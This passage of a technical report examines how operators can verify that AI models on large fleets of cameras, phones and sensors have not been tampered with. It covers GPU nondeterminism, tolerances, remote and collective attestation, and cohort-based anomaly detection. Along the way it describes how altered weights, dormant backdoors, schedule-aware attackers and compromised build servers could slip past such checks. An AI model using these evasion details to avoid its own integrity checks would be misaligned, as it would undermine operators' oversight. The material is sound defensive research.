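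In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three NVIDIA data-centre chips, the A100, L40S and H100. They gave each chip identical inputs for seven matrix multiplications, the main operation in a neural network. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's standard library did not produce identical bits on all three chips for any of the seven. Where two chips disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, though by at most about five millionths of the outputs' scale. Changing the batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together, also changed the results.

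These tiny differences can lead to different answers. In 16-bit arithmetic, intact models produced different text on at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the test problems, depending on the model and the test.

Differences are easier to see in a model's scores than in its answers. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the same model answers a yes-or-no question on three set-ups. The scores differ on all three, but the answer changes on only one. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference changes the answer only when two answers are nearly tied.

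This is a problem for sensitive samples and edge-points. Near a decision boundary, two answers are nearly tied, so rounding can change the output just as tampering can. The claims of zero false positives should hold when the reference and the device have the same hardware and software, but they may fail in a mixed fleet.

#### Evidence from devices

Data-centre chips are not cameras, and less evidence exists for small devices. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 100,000 artificial models on five platforms, including an Apple Mac. They counted two outputs a and b as equal if

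|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 · |b|.

The Mac's outputs differed from an NVIDIA chip's by more than this tolerance on about 14% of the models. The figure was about 5% for a Huawei chip, 0.4% for Intel and 0.2% for AMD. The causes included rounding, faulty implementations of some operations, and different treatment of special values such as infinity. The team built its models by joining random pieces of real ones, so an ordinary detector's outputs would probably differ less often between chips.

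On phones, the camera can affect a model's output more than the processor does. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues found that different phone models classified 14% to 17% of images differently, even though the phones had nearly identical views. Image compression and the phones' image processing caused much of this. An operator can avoid the problem by sending the test image straight to the model as numbers, but the test then skips the preprocessing code, which an attacker might also have changed.

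One advantage of cameras is that their models often use 8-bit integers. Chen (2026) explains in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* that integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. Without overflow, differences can arise only when the chip scales and rounds each layer's result.

### What a tolerance lets through

The simplest way to keep exact comparison is to have a reference device for each type in the fleet, with the same chip, runtime and batch size. An operator with five chip types would need five reference devices, which receive every update when the fleet does. Even then, outputs may not match exactly, since *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites work by Schlögl and colleagues that found unexpected differences across platforms and sometimes within one.

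The verifier can instead accept small differences. Suppose intact cameras give a test image an intruder score between 0.731 and 0.735, depending on the chip. If the verifier accepts any score in this range, rounding no longer causes false positives. But an altered model that gives the image a score of 0.734 also passes.

A tolerance does not work with hashes, because two numbers that differ in the last digit have unrelated hashes. Rounding the numbers before hashing them helps less than one might expect. If two devices differ by 0.00001 and both round to the nearest 0.01, a given value has a chance of about 0.1% of falling on different sides of a rounding edge. With 512 values, the chance that at least one does so is

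1 − 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 40%,

and one is enough to change the hash. To use a tolerance with TrustSeed, the device would have to sign and send the values themselves. For 512 values of 4 bytes each, that is only 2 kilobytes.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a tolerance from data. Its method checks whether cloud companies run the language models they advertise. A verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and scores each token by how far it departs from the copy's choice. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which it sets beforehand using scores from set-ups it knows to be honest.

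With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit versions of a model from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect. When the honest set-ups included two types of chip, the normal range widened, and for one model the test had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of the output. It did much better when both sides had the same chip. An operator should therefore set a separate tolerance for each type of device, because a single range for the whole fleet has to be wide enough to cover the most unusual type.

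Chen's experiments show that even the smallest tolerance can let faults through. Chen took data from 196 layers of a language model, introduced faults, and ran a set of checks on the results. Five of the faults affected the scaling and rounding at the end of a layer, and the checks never detected four of them. Each of these faults moved an output by at most one step, to the next number that the 16-bit format can represent. A tolerance smaller than one step would reject correct results. By contrast, giving the two versions different inputs could move outputs by tens of thousands of steps. Chen tested faulty arithmetic, not altered weights, but any tampering with an equally small effect on the test outputs would also go undetected.

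#### Making the results identical

The differences can also be removed, as Chen did for 8-bit models by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two. Multiplying by 1/64 normally changes only a number's exponent and causes no rounding, whereas multiplying by 0.0137 usually requires rounding. With the new factors, two software libraries produced identical bits in all 196 layers, up from 8, and identical text for all eight prompts, up from none. The models' perplexity changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%, so any loss in quality was small. But Chen ran everything on one RTX 4090, so the results don't show whether different chips would also agree.

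Cooper and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication code that always adds in the same order. It produced identical bits on the three NVIDIA chips in all seven test cases. Other parts of the model still used the standard code, and the final scores were exactly equal for 98.4% of tokens on the A100 and L40S, but for only 9.6% when the comparison included the H100. A verifier with an H100 would therefore still reject most hashes from an intact model on an A100.

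### VERA: evidence from the processor's counters

A device can also report indirect signs of how the model ran. Processors have hardware performance counters, which count internal events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to detect adversarial inputs, which someone has subtly modified to make an intact model give a wrong answer. For example, a pattern on a jacket can stop the camera from recognising a person. Such inputs can activate different neurons than ordinary inputs do, which may change the counts.

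Counter values can reveal private information, so VERA does not send them to the model's owner. The device first commits to the value by publishing a coded version that hides the number but prevents the device from changing it later. It then produces a zero-knowledge range proof, a cryptographic proof that the number lies between two limits, which reveals nothing else about the number. The limits come from earlier measurements on normal inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues report that verification adds a few milliseconds, and the device can spread the work of producing proofs over a batch of inferences. They tested VERA on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

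VERA may miss altered weights. A model with a few flipped bits performs the same operations on the same amount of data, so its counters might stay in the normal range even if its answers are useless. A backdoored model might also look normal until it receives the trigger. In addition, a range proof shows only that the committed number is within the limits. If malware can choose the number before the device commits to it, a false reading can still have a valid proof, so the device needs a trusted way to read the counter.

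## Collecting proofs from a whole fleet

The checks described so far involve one verifier and one camera. An operator with a million devices has to run them on every device, choose how often to do so, and decide what it means when a device sends nothing.

### Load and delay

If each device reports every six hours, the verifier receives

1,000,000 ÷ (6 × 3,600 s) ≈ 46 reports per second.

The verifier has to check at least one signature per report. In *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a design for attesting the control units in cars, checking 100 separate signatures took 15.47 seconds in the test set-up. At that speed, checking 46 reports a second would take eight servers. The paper puts the time at about 5 milliseconds per signature on production security hardware, so one such unit could handle the same load while busy less than a quarter of the time.

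Peak load is harder to handle than average load. If 200,000 cameras restart within a minute after a power cut and each reports immediately, the verifier gets about 3,300 reports a second. Devices should therefore wait a random time before they report.

The interval between checks also determines how quickly the operator finds out about tampering. With a check every T hours, the verifier discovers lasting tampering T/2 hours after it began on average, and T hours at worst. If the tampering lasts only d hours, with d less than T, and its timing is random, the chance of catching it is d/T. For a million devices:

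| Interval | Reports per second | Average delay for lasting tampering | Chance of catching one hour of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 | 12 hours | 4% |
| 6 hours | 46 | 3 hours | 17% |
| 1 hour | 278 | 30 minutes | 100% |

With the six-hour interval, an attacker who tampers for an hour on ten random occasions has an 84% chance of overlapping with at least one check. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid them all.

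These figures assume that the device takes a new measurement for every report and does not just sign its start-up values again.

### Devices that measure themselves

Some devices are often offline, such as a sensor that connects once a day to save its battery. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, have the device measure its own memory on a schedule and keep the results until a verifier collects them. Each record contains

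time, H(memory), MAC(K, time, H(memory)).

The last part is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key K can compute. Only the protected measuring code and the verifier have K, so the records can be kept in ordinary memory. Malware can delete records but not forge them, and a missing record is suspicious.

The system therefore has two intervals, T_M between measurements and T_C between collections. The chance of catching brief tampering that lasts for a time d is d/T_M, and lasting tampering is detected after about (T_C + T_M)/2 on average. A sensor that measures itself every hour and reports once a day would reveal any tampering that lasts an hour or more, with an average delay of 12.5 hours. A single check per day would require the same number of reports but catch one hour of tampering only 4% of the time.

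The device needs a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could delete the record that reveals it, set the clock back and leave. The device would then record a clean measurement for the same time. Carpent and colleagues also suggest measuring at irregular intervals, which the device derives from the secret key so that malware cannot predict them.

Storage is rarely a problem. If each record holds a 32-byte hash, a 32-byte tag and an 8-byte timestamp, three weeks of hourly records take up 36 kilobytes. Measuring memory can be slow, though. A 1 GHz board needed 0.29 seconds for 10 MB, so a 5 MB detector would take about 0.14 seconds but a 4 GB language model almost two minutes. An 8 MHz chip needed 7 seconds for just 10 KB. A device could abort a measurement when it has urgent work, but malware could then claim that every missing measurement was aborted.

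### Neighbours that check each other

The usual argument for checking devices as a group, made in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), is that running the protocol separately with each device does not scale. Judging by the load figures, cameras with their own internet connections can probably manage without group checks. The argument is stronger for sensors that communicate over slow radio links and can reach only their neighbours.

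In collective attestation, devices check their neighbours and pass up a combined result. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, describe what they believe to be the first such scheme. When a device joins the network, it agrees on a secret key with each neighbour and gives them a certificate, signed by the operator, with the approved hash of its software. A check then works as follows:

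1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device.
2. That device asks its neighbours for evidence, they ask theirs, and so on. Each device treats the first one that asked it as its parent, so the requests form a tree.
3. Each device measures its software and sends the result to its parent with a MAC.
4. The parent compares the result with the certificate. It adds up how many devices below it took part and how many passed, and sends both totals to its own parent.
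5. The first device signs the final totals together with its own measurement and the nonce.

In a network of eight sensors, the verifier should receive the totals 7 and 7, because the first device reports on itself separately. If one sensor at the edge of the tree has altered firmware, only six of the seven pass.

Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. In tree-shaped networks, run time grew logarithmically with the number of devices and stayed below 1.6 seconds on a 24 MHz chip and below 25 seconds on an 8 MHz chip. The 25-second figure seems to leave out the final signature, which takes 56.9 seconds on the slower chip according to the paper's table. Run time also depends heavily on the network's shape. By the paper's formula, a million of the slower devices in a single chain would take about five days.

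The two totals don't show which device failed or how, so the operator cannot tell a harmless old version from a backdoor. This can be an advantage, for instance when an outside maintenance firm has to check a factory without learning how it is set up. But an operator that wants to repair a device needs to know which one failed. In an extension of SEDA, each parent adds the identity of any child that fails. The messages get longer with every failure, so Asokan and colleagues recommend the extension where few devices are likely to fail.

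Another extension checks only a random sample of devices. According to Asokan and colleagues, sampling about 9% of devices in networks of more than 100,000 is enough for a confidence level of 95% and an interval of 1%. Such a sample can estimate the share of compromised devices, but it would miss a single tampered device 91% of the time.

Collective attestation also requires trust in the devices that do the checking. An attacker who physically extracts the keys of one device in SEDA can forge the results for all devices below it in the tree. One remedy is for both a device's parent and its grandparent to check it. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another scheme, ESDRA, in which several neighbours check a device and can accuse it by name, and the result depends on how trustworthy each neighbour is. *SeCA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues) points out that trees are also unsuitable for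 drones and other devices whose neighbours keep changing.

### Many devices and many verifiers

Several parties, such as the operator, an insurer and the building's owner, may want to check the same devices. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) summarises a scheme called SCRAPS, in which a program on a blockchain checks each device and any number of verifiers can then fetch the evidence.

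*PRIVÉ*, by El Kassem, Hellemans and colleagues (2025), lets any third party start a check. Simple devices sign their evidence and send it to a gateway, which multiplies the signatures into one. A main gateway combines the results from the other gateways. The verifier checks the combined signature against the approved configurations and counts the devices to detect any that are missing.

A Raspberry Pi Pico, a very cheap microcontroller board, took about 0.2 seconds to sign. Checking 256 combined signatures took 0.61 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, about four times as fast as checking them one by one. But the checking time grows with the number of devices and would reach about 39 minutes for a million on the same computer. The report also has to include a public key for every device, which offsets part of the data saved by combining the signatures.

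### Getting reference values to the verifier

A verifier can approve a new model only if it already has the model's reference value. A manufacturer or developer can list these values in a signed file, using a format such as CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). The chip maker could supply one file for the firmware and the operator another for its model. *TrustMee* (2026) cites a draft that adapts CoRIM to evidence from AMD's server processors.

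For a large fleet, the operator would make this part of its release process:

1. The build server produces the model files for every chip type and hashes them.
2. The operator signs the update and the list of new reference values.
3. The verifier checks the signature on the list and loads the values.
4. One test device of each type installs the update and passes attestation.
5. The operator sends the update to 1% of the fleet, then to 10%, and then to the rest.
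6. Once few devices still run the old version, the operator removes its reference values.

If the operator started step 5 before step 3, the first 10,000 devices to install the update would fail attestation even though nothing was wrong with them. They could then lose their permissions. In *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024) started a computer with a kernel that was not on the list of their Keylime-based attestation system. The verifier raised the alarm within 7 seconds, and the system withdrew the computer's permissions. It would have done the same if the kernel had been approved but nobody had added its reference value.

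The old values have to stay valid for a while because some devices are switched off or offline during an update. Both versions pass during this overlap, but the verifier can still compare each device's report with its previous one. A camera that goes from version 6 back to version 5 deserves attention even though both versions are on the list.

Collective attestation complicates updates because a device's neighbours also need its new values. In SEDA, an updated device sends its new certificate to all its neighbours.

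### Missing reports

A missing report may mean a flat battery, a lost network connection, or an attacker who has blocked the program that sends the evidence. Asokan and colleagues count every silent device as compromised, arguing that it is not working properly whatever the cause. This rule is reasonable for an always-on factory network, but it would produce far too many alarms in a fleet of phones or battery-powered sensors.

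The operator can compare each device with its expected reporting rate. To judge a day-long silence, the operator should use the actual frequency of such silences, because the fault that causes one missed report often causes the next. Treating missed reports as independent would make long silences seem much rarer than they are. For example, if wired cameras normally deliver 99% of their reports and battery-powered ones 90%, the calculated probability of missing four in a row would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, for a wired camera and 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, for a battery-powered one.

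Even then, the rate separates the causes only in part. If 5,000 devices in a fleet of a million are silent all day for ordinary reasons, and attackers have blocked the agents on ten others, the chance that a given silent device is one of the ten is

10 ÷ 5,010 ≈ 0.2%.

Other information helps, but an attacker can imitate most of it:

| Cause | Typical sign | Why the sign is not proof |
|---|---|---|
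| Flat battery | Earlier reports show a falling charge | Malware can report a false charge |
| Lost network | Nearby devices fall silent at the same time | An attacker can cut the connection for the whole site |
| Blocked agent | Images still arrive but evidence does not | The agent may have crashed |

Self-measurement makes it easier to tell afterwards why a device didn't respond. A device that only lost its network connection has a complete set of records when it reconnects, while a flat battery or malware that deletes records leaves a gap.

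Missing reports are also a risk when devices report without a request from the verifier, as in *SeED*, by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni (2017). This design prevents attackers from overwhelming a device with fake requests, but it relies on a possibly compromised device to start the report, so the verifier has to know when to expect one.

A device that briefly goes offline may be under physical attack, because an attacker needs to keep it offline while opening it and extracting its keys. Hsu and colleagues describe DARPA, in which neighbouring devices regularly exchange short messages called heartbeats and report any device that misses one. The heartbeats have to be frequent enough that at least one is due while the attacked device is offline.

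An operator can act without knowing why a device has stopped reporting by giving each passed check an expiry time. For example, a server could accept a camera's images only if the camera passed within the last 12 hours. An attacker who wants to send false images to the server then gains very little by blocking the agent. Blocking it may still work for a phone owner who wants to use an assistant offline with its safety filter disabled.

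### Privacy of the evidence

Evidence that identifies a device can also reveal information about its owner. If a phone signs every report with the same attestation key, the verifier can see when the phone is in use, and two companies that receive its reports can combine their records. This matters for an app on a million private phones, but hardly at all for cameras in the operator's own warehouse.

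Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which TPM 2.0 supports, lets a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. In outline:

1. The device's TPM chooses a secret number t and proves to an issuer that it is a genuine TPM. The issuer gives it a credential for t without learning t.
2. For each report, the device disguises the credential with fresh random numbers. It signs the evidence and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret with a valid credential.
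3. The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key.

The device can also attach a pseudonym, computed as

nym = H(b)ᵗ,

where b is a piece of text called the basename. The same device always has the same pseudonym for the same basename, so the verifier can link its reports. With a new basename for every report, the verifier cannot link them.

DAA hides the signer but not the contents of the evidence. If only three phones in the fleet have a particular combination of firmware and model version, evidence containing that combination must come from one of those three.

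Anonymity also makes tampering harder to deal with, because an operator might learn that one phone in a million has a backdoored model but be unable to find that phone. El Kassem and colleagues address this with a trusted party called the opener. Each gateway gives the opener a tracing key derived from its secret t, and the opener tries the keys until one matches the pseudonym in a report. That gateway can then identify the simple devices connected to it.

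This does not solve the problem, because the opener can also identify intact gateways from their reports. Those gateways stay anonymous only if the opener uses the keys solely after a failure. A gateway in the wrong state also cannot sign, because its TPM blocks use of the key, so the opener would presumably have to find it by elimination.

El Kassem and colleagues claim that PRIVÉ also hides the devices' configurations from the verifier. But the verifier checks the combined signature against a list of approved configurations, one for each device. If the check succeeds, the verifier knows every device's configuration, even if it does not know who owns each device.

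For an app on private phones, the operator could use its own name as the basename. It could then see when the same pseudonym failed several times and stop accepting data from it, without learning who owns the phone. Another company with a different basename could not match its pseudonyms to the operator's. If the owner is a victim of malware rather than the attacker, the operator can still show a warning in the app, but the malware may be able to suppress it.

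## Comparing each device with its cohort

The operator can compare a hash with a reference value, but some useful signs of tampering have none. Nobody can say in advance exactly how long the warehouse camera should take to process an image, because that depends on the chip, the temperature and what else the camera is doing. The operator can, however, check whether it takes about as long as similar cameras do. A cohort is a group of devices that should behave alike, for example because they have the same hardware, firmware and model version. The cohort baseline is the normal range of a quantity across the cohort, which the operator estimates from the devices' own reports.

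| Quantity | How tampering might change it | Ordinary cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Latency (time per image) | An added branch or a different model takes longer | Hot weather slows the processor |
| Power use | Malware keeps the processor busy | More people walk past the camera |
| Confidence scores | Altered weights make the model less certain | Fog or a dirty lens |
| Rate of failed checks | Someone has changed files on many devices | An update stops halfway |

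These changes all have ordinary causes, so an unusual value is a reason to examine a device but does not prove tampering. Malware can also falsify any value a device reports about itself.

### Choosing the cohort

If a cohort is too broad, normal differences between devices hide the abnormal ones. Suppose half the cameras in a cohort have a chip that takes 40 milliseconds per image, and the other half have one that takes 90. If a camera with the faster chip slows to 70 milliseconds, its time is near the middle of the cohort's range, even though every other camera with that chip takes about 40.

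Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) found in *DÏoT* that broad baselines can also cause false positives. Their system looks for infected household devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, by monitoring their network traffic. A gateway in the home runs a small neural network that estimates how likely each data packet is, given the 20 packets before it. If more than half of 250 consecutive packets have a probability below 1%, the gateway raises an alarm.

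The team sorted 33 devices into 23 types and trained one network for each type. The system produced no false positives in a one-week test with 14 devices in real homes. It detected 95.6% of the attack traffic from five devices that the team had infected with the Mirai malware. A single network for all types detected slightly more (97.21%), but it flagged 0.67% of the normal traffic, which would mean about eight false positives a day.

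The test found no false positives in 14 device-weeks, but that is too little data to show that they are rare. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/14, or 0.2 per device per week. At that rate, a fleet of a million devices would produce about 200,000 false positives a week. DÏoT examines network traffic, so it could miss a camera with altered weights, which may send the same kinds of packets as before.

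Devices with the same hardware and software may still do different jobs. In *Self-organized Modeling for Vehicle Fleet Based Fault Detection*, Byttner, Rögnvaldsson and Svensson propose sending a deviating vehicle for diagnosis only if the driver's behaviour cannot explain the deviation. Similarly, a camera's model will usually be less confident in a dark loading bay than in a bright corridor, so the operator might also group cameras by type of site.

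Each further division makes the cohorts smaller. Five chip types, four firmware versions, three model versions and ten types of site make 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 600 cohorts. A million cameras would average about 1,700 per cohort, but some cohorts would have only a few cameras.

Small cohorts also make individual phones easier to identify. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI built into operating systems, and the audit reports omit cohorts below a fixed minimum size for this reason.

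### Partial pooling for small cohorts

If a cohort of 20 cameras has one failed check in five days, its failure rate is 1 in 100 camera-days, or 1%. That is five times a typical rate of 0.2%, but it may well be chance. At the typical rate, a cohort of this size would have at least one failure in 18% of five-day periods.

Partial pooling combines the cohort's data with data from a larger group, and gives the cohort's own data more weight as they accumulate. For a failure rate, the formula is

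pooled rate = (f + k · p) ÷ (n + k),

where f is the number of failures in n device-days, p is the rate in the larger group, and k sets the strength of the pooling. In effect, the operator adds k imaginary device-days of typical behaviour. With p = 0.2% and k = 1,000, two cohorts with the same raw rate get very different results:

| Cohort | Device-days | Failures | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
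| 20 cameras for 5 days | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.27% |
| 2,000 cameras for 5 days | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.93% |

The best value of k depends on how much the true rates of large cohorts differ. If they are nearly the same, a small cohort's true rate is probably similar, so k should be large. A k of 1,000 is suitable if the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points.

The larger group should resemble the small cohort as closely as possible. For cameras with a rare firmware version, other cameras with the same chip are a better choice than the whole fleet. However, if an attacker targets just those 20 cameras, pooling will make their high failure rate look nearly normal until more data arrive.

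Another way to get more data is to collect it from more places. Nguyen and colleagues needed less than 25 hours of traffic to eliminate false positives for one type of smart plug. If ten homes contribute, each needs to supply only about 2.5 hours.

### Testing one device

To judge a single camera, the operator needs a typical value for the cohort and a measure of how much intact cameras vary. The mean and standard deviation are the usual choices, but a few bad devices can distort both. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality control, recommend the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. To find the MAD, the operator takes each device's distance from the median, and then the median of those distances. The robust z-score of a device with the value x is

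z = 0.6745 · (x − median) ÷ MAD.

The factor 0.6745 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations, because the MAD of a normal distribution is about 0.6745 standard deviations.

Suppose the median confidence score in a cohort is 0.91 and the MAD is 0.01. A camera with a score of 0.84 has

z = 0.6745 · (0.84 − 0.91) ÷ 0.01 ≈ −4.7.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging values beyond 3.5 in either direction, so the operator should examine this camera.

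They also show that the ordinary z-score can miss extreme values. In a set of ten measurements, eight are between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. The two extreme values increase the mean and the standard deviation so much that their ordinary z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91, while their robust z-scores are about 26. In a set of n values, no ordinary z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values, so the common cut-off of 3 would never flag any of them.

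Larger cohorts have the same problem. Suppose an attacker lowers the confidence scores of 20% of the cameras from about 0.91 to 0.60. If the intact scores follow a normal distribution, the two methods give:

| Method | Centre | Spread | z-score of an altered camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.12 | −2 |
| Median and MAD | 0.905 | 0.014 | −15 |

The median barely moves because it depends on the middle of the ranking, not on how low the lowest scores are. This protection lasts until about half the cohort is bad.

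A cut-off of 3.5 is too low for automatic action in a large fleet. Even if the data were normally distributed, about 465 in a million intact devices would exceed it for each quantity the operator tests. Iglewicz and Hoaglin intend the cut-off as a prompt to investigate. If several devices deviate by the same amount, the cohort may contain two different groups and need dividing.

The formula also fails when more than half of the devices report the same value, because the MAD is then 0. This usually happens with failed checks, since most devices have none on most days. Failed checks need a test that counts them across the cohort.

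### Testing the whole cohort

Suppose a cohort has 2,000 devices, and each has a 0.2% chance of failing a check on any day for ordinary reasons. On average, four devices fail each day. If 15 fail on the same day, none of them is remarkable on its own, but the total is. If failures are independent, the total approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, so

P(15 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁴ · 4ⁱ/i! (for i from 0 to 14) ≈ 0.00002,

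or 2 in 100,000. An operator with 5,000 such cohorts, and therefore ten million devices, would get

5,000 × 0.00002 = 0.1 false alarms per day,

which is one every ten days.

The test detects large attacks but can miss small ones. If tampering makes 15 or more additional devices fail, it always triggers an alarm. If tampering makes ten additional devices fail, it triggers an alarm only when at least five others fail on the same day, which happens 37% of the time.

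Failures are often correlated, because a power cut or a heatwave can affect many devices at once. Suppose that on one day in 100, a harmless shared cause triples the expected number of failures to 12. On such a day, the chance of 15 or more failures is 23%. The 5,000 cohorts would then average about 11 false alarms a day instead of one every ten days.

The operator can instead set the threshold from past data. In a year, 5,000 cohorts provide 1.8 million daily totals, enough to show how often a cohort has 15 failures in a day. After an alarm, the operator looks for what the failing devices have in common.

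Averages can also reveal changes too small to notice on one device. The DeepPayload backdoor adds up to 2 milliseconds of delay. If a cohort has a median latency of 40 milliseconds and a MAD of 1, a camera 2 milliseconds slower than the median has a robust z-score of only 1.3. But if the cameras vary independently, the average of 2,000 cameras varies by only about 0.03 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond increase across the cohort would be obvious.

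In *Community Epidemic Detection Using Time-Correlated Anomalies*, Oliner, Kulkarni and Aiken (2010) used this principle to detect malicious code. Their system, Syzygy, monitors many copies of the same application and looks for anomalies that occur at the same time. They report that it works in a large group even when the malicious code imitates normal behaviour and takes different forms.

### Four years of data from city buses

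The most detailed field test of these ideas comes from vehicle maintenance. Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, monitored 19 Swedish city buses from August 2011 to August 2015. Their method has no fixed definition of a healthy bus and assumes only that most of the fleet is healthy. In the version that uses histograms, it works as follows:

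1. Each bus summarises a signal, such as the reading of its engine temperature gauge, as a daily histogram.
2. A server collects a week of histograms from the fleet, up to 7 × 19 = 133, and calculates the distance between each pair.
3. To test one bus, the server sets aside that bus's histograms and finds the most central one among the rest.
4. It calculates what share of the other buses' histograms are farther from the centre than the tested bus's histogram. For a healthy bus, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
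5. It averages the share over 30 days and flags the bus if the average is improbably low.

Histograms can reveal changes that an average would miss. Some exhaust sensors that were about to fail still had a normal average, but their readings covered a narrower range. The distance between two histograms P and Q is

H(P, Q) = √(½ · Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)²),

which is between 0 and 1. The same measure would work for a camera's confidence scores. Suppose a cohort's scores are low 25% of the time, medium 50% and high 25%. A camera whose scores are always medium could have the same average, but its distance from the cohort's histogram would be 0.54.

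Temperature gauge readings deviated at some point on 16 of the 19 buses. Repair records explained at least five cases with certainty, and four of these had the same cause, a cooling fan that always ran at full speed. The buses had no built-in warning for this fault. The researchers thought the first case was a data error until a repair made the deviation disappear.

Many other deviations coincided with plausible repairs, but some had harmless causes. Several buses, for example, were flagged after standing in a warm workshop for days. The team's first threshold would have produced less than one false alarm per signal in ten years across the whole fleet if the data had been independent, but Rögnvaldsson and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation does not hold in practice.

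The results for air compressors were poor. Some buses started to deviate from the rest of the fleet when they got a new compressor, possibly because it was stronger than the old ones in the other buses. A repaired camera could likewise be an outlier in an ageing cohort.

The team also tried a method that calibrates itself during the first 200 days and does not compare buses with each other, but it repeatedly flagged buses in winter. The fleet comparison avoided this problem because all the buses went through the same winter.

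### Limited evidence for AI models

No published field study appears to have used cohort baselines to check attestation evidence or the integrity of AI models. The methods come from network security, quality control and vehicle maintenance, and operators would have to measure the methods' error rates on their own fleets.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, behaviour baselines alone detected 56% of attacks and produced 317 false positives a day. The best way of combining warning signs reduced the false positives to between 13 and 19 a day. The study did not test cohorts of devices, but its results suggest that an operator should combine latency, confidence scores and failed checks before acting.

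*ProvAgent* (2026), which uses language models to investigate security alarms, compares each suspect with its closest match and with normal peers. It instructs the model to treat a difference as an attack only if the unusual behaviour is itself suspicious. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* is closer to this subject because it compares the behaviour of on-device AI before and after an update, but it does not measure how well the comparison detects problems.

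### When the whole cohort is compromised

Cohort comparison fails if an attacker changes every device at once. Suppose the attacker breaks into the operator's build server and puts an altered model into version 7. The operator signs the version, registers its hash and sends it to all the cameras, which then pass attestation. If the altered model lowers the median confidence score from 0.91 to 0.84, a camera at 0.84 has a z-score of 0, and a camera that missed the update and still scores 0.91 becomes the outlier.

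The winter alarms on the buses show that keeping the old baseline forever is not a good solution. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also warns that false positives may increase as normal behaviour changes.

DÏoT treats a sudden wave of alarms for one type of device as the result of a firmware update, so it cancels the alarms and learns the new behaviour. To avoid mistaking a malware outbreak for an update, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a human expert confirm the cancellation. But the expert could easily approve a signed malicious update, because it is a real update. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that manufacturers do not ship compromised devices.

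The operator needs comparisons that do not depend on the cohort. One is with a fixed reference, such as a set of test images with known answers and a minimum confidence score. The images stay the same, so the weather and the season do not affect the result. The operator should keep the images and answers off the build server, where an attacker could change them along with the model.

The previous version can also serve as a baseline. During a gradual rollout, some cameras run version 7 while others still run version 6, so the operator can compare the two groups under the same conditions. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* proposes this kind of comparison, with the region, policy and type of task held constant.

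After the rollout, the operator can keep a few randomly chosen devices on the old version for several weeks. If it keeps 20 of the 2,000 cameras on the old version, their average confidence score varies by about 0.003, so a difference between 0.91 and 0.90 would usually be visible. Detecting a smaller difference would require more cameras. These cameras don't get security fixes during this time, so the group should be small and the period short.

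Updates are supposed to change things, so a difference between versions does not prove tampering. The developer should state the expected changes before the release so that the operator can pause the rollout if other changes appear.

A backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger would not change the confidence scores, but it might change the latency. The average latency of 20 held-back cameras varies by about 0.3 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond delay could alert the operator, unless the update also included legitimate changes that slow the model.

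The operator should also compare each release with a much older one. Otherwise an attacker could shift the baseline through a series of updates, each too small a change to notice.

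## Grouping failures to find their cause

Suppose the warehouse camera reports a hash for its model file that is not on the verifier's list. The operator may have forgotten to register a new build, a storage chip may have corrupted the file, or an attacker may have replaced it. The operator cannot tell which from one camera's report. If 119 other devices fail at about the same time, the operator can look for what they have in common. An unregistered build gives every device that installed it the same unlisted hash, whereas faulty storage chips usually damage each file differently.

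For this, the operator needs a record of each failure with the following fields:

| Field | What it can help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Failed component | Whether the problem is in the firmware, the runtime or the model |
| Observed digest (the hash the device reported) | Whether several devices have the same wrong file |
| Hardware, including chip revision | A defective batch, or a build meant for one chip |
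| Build and model version | A bad release |
| Region and site | A local attacker or a power problem |
| Time of the first failure | Whether the failures began together |
| Update history | Whether they followed an update |

A verifier that stores only "passed" or "failed" loses the observed digest, which is often the most useful field.

### Searching for over-represented attributes

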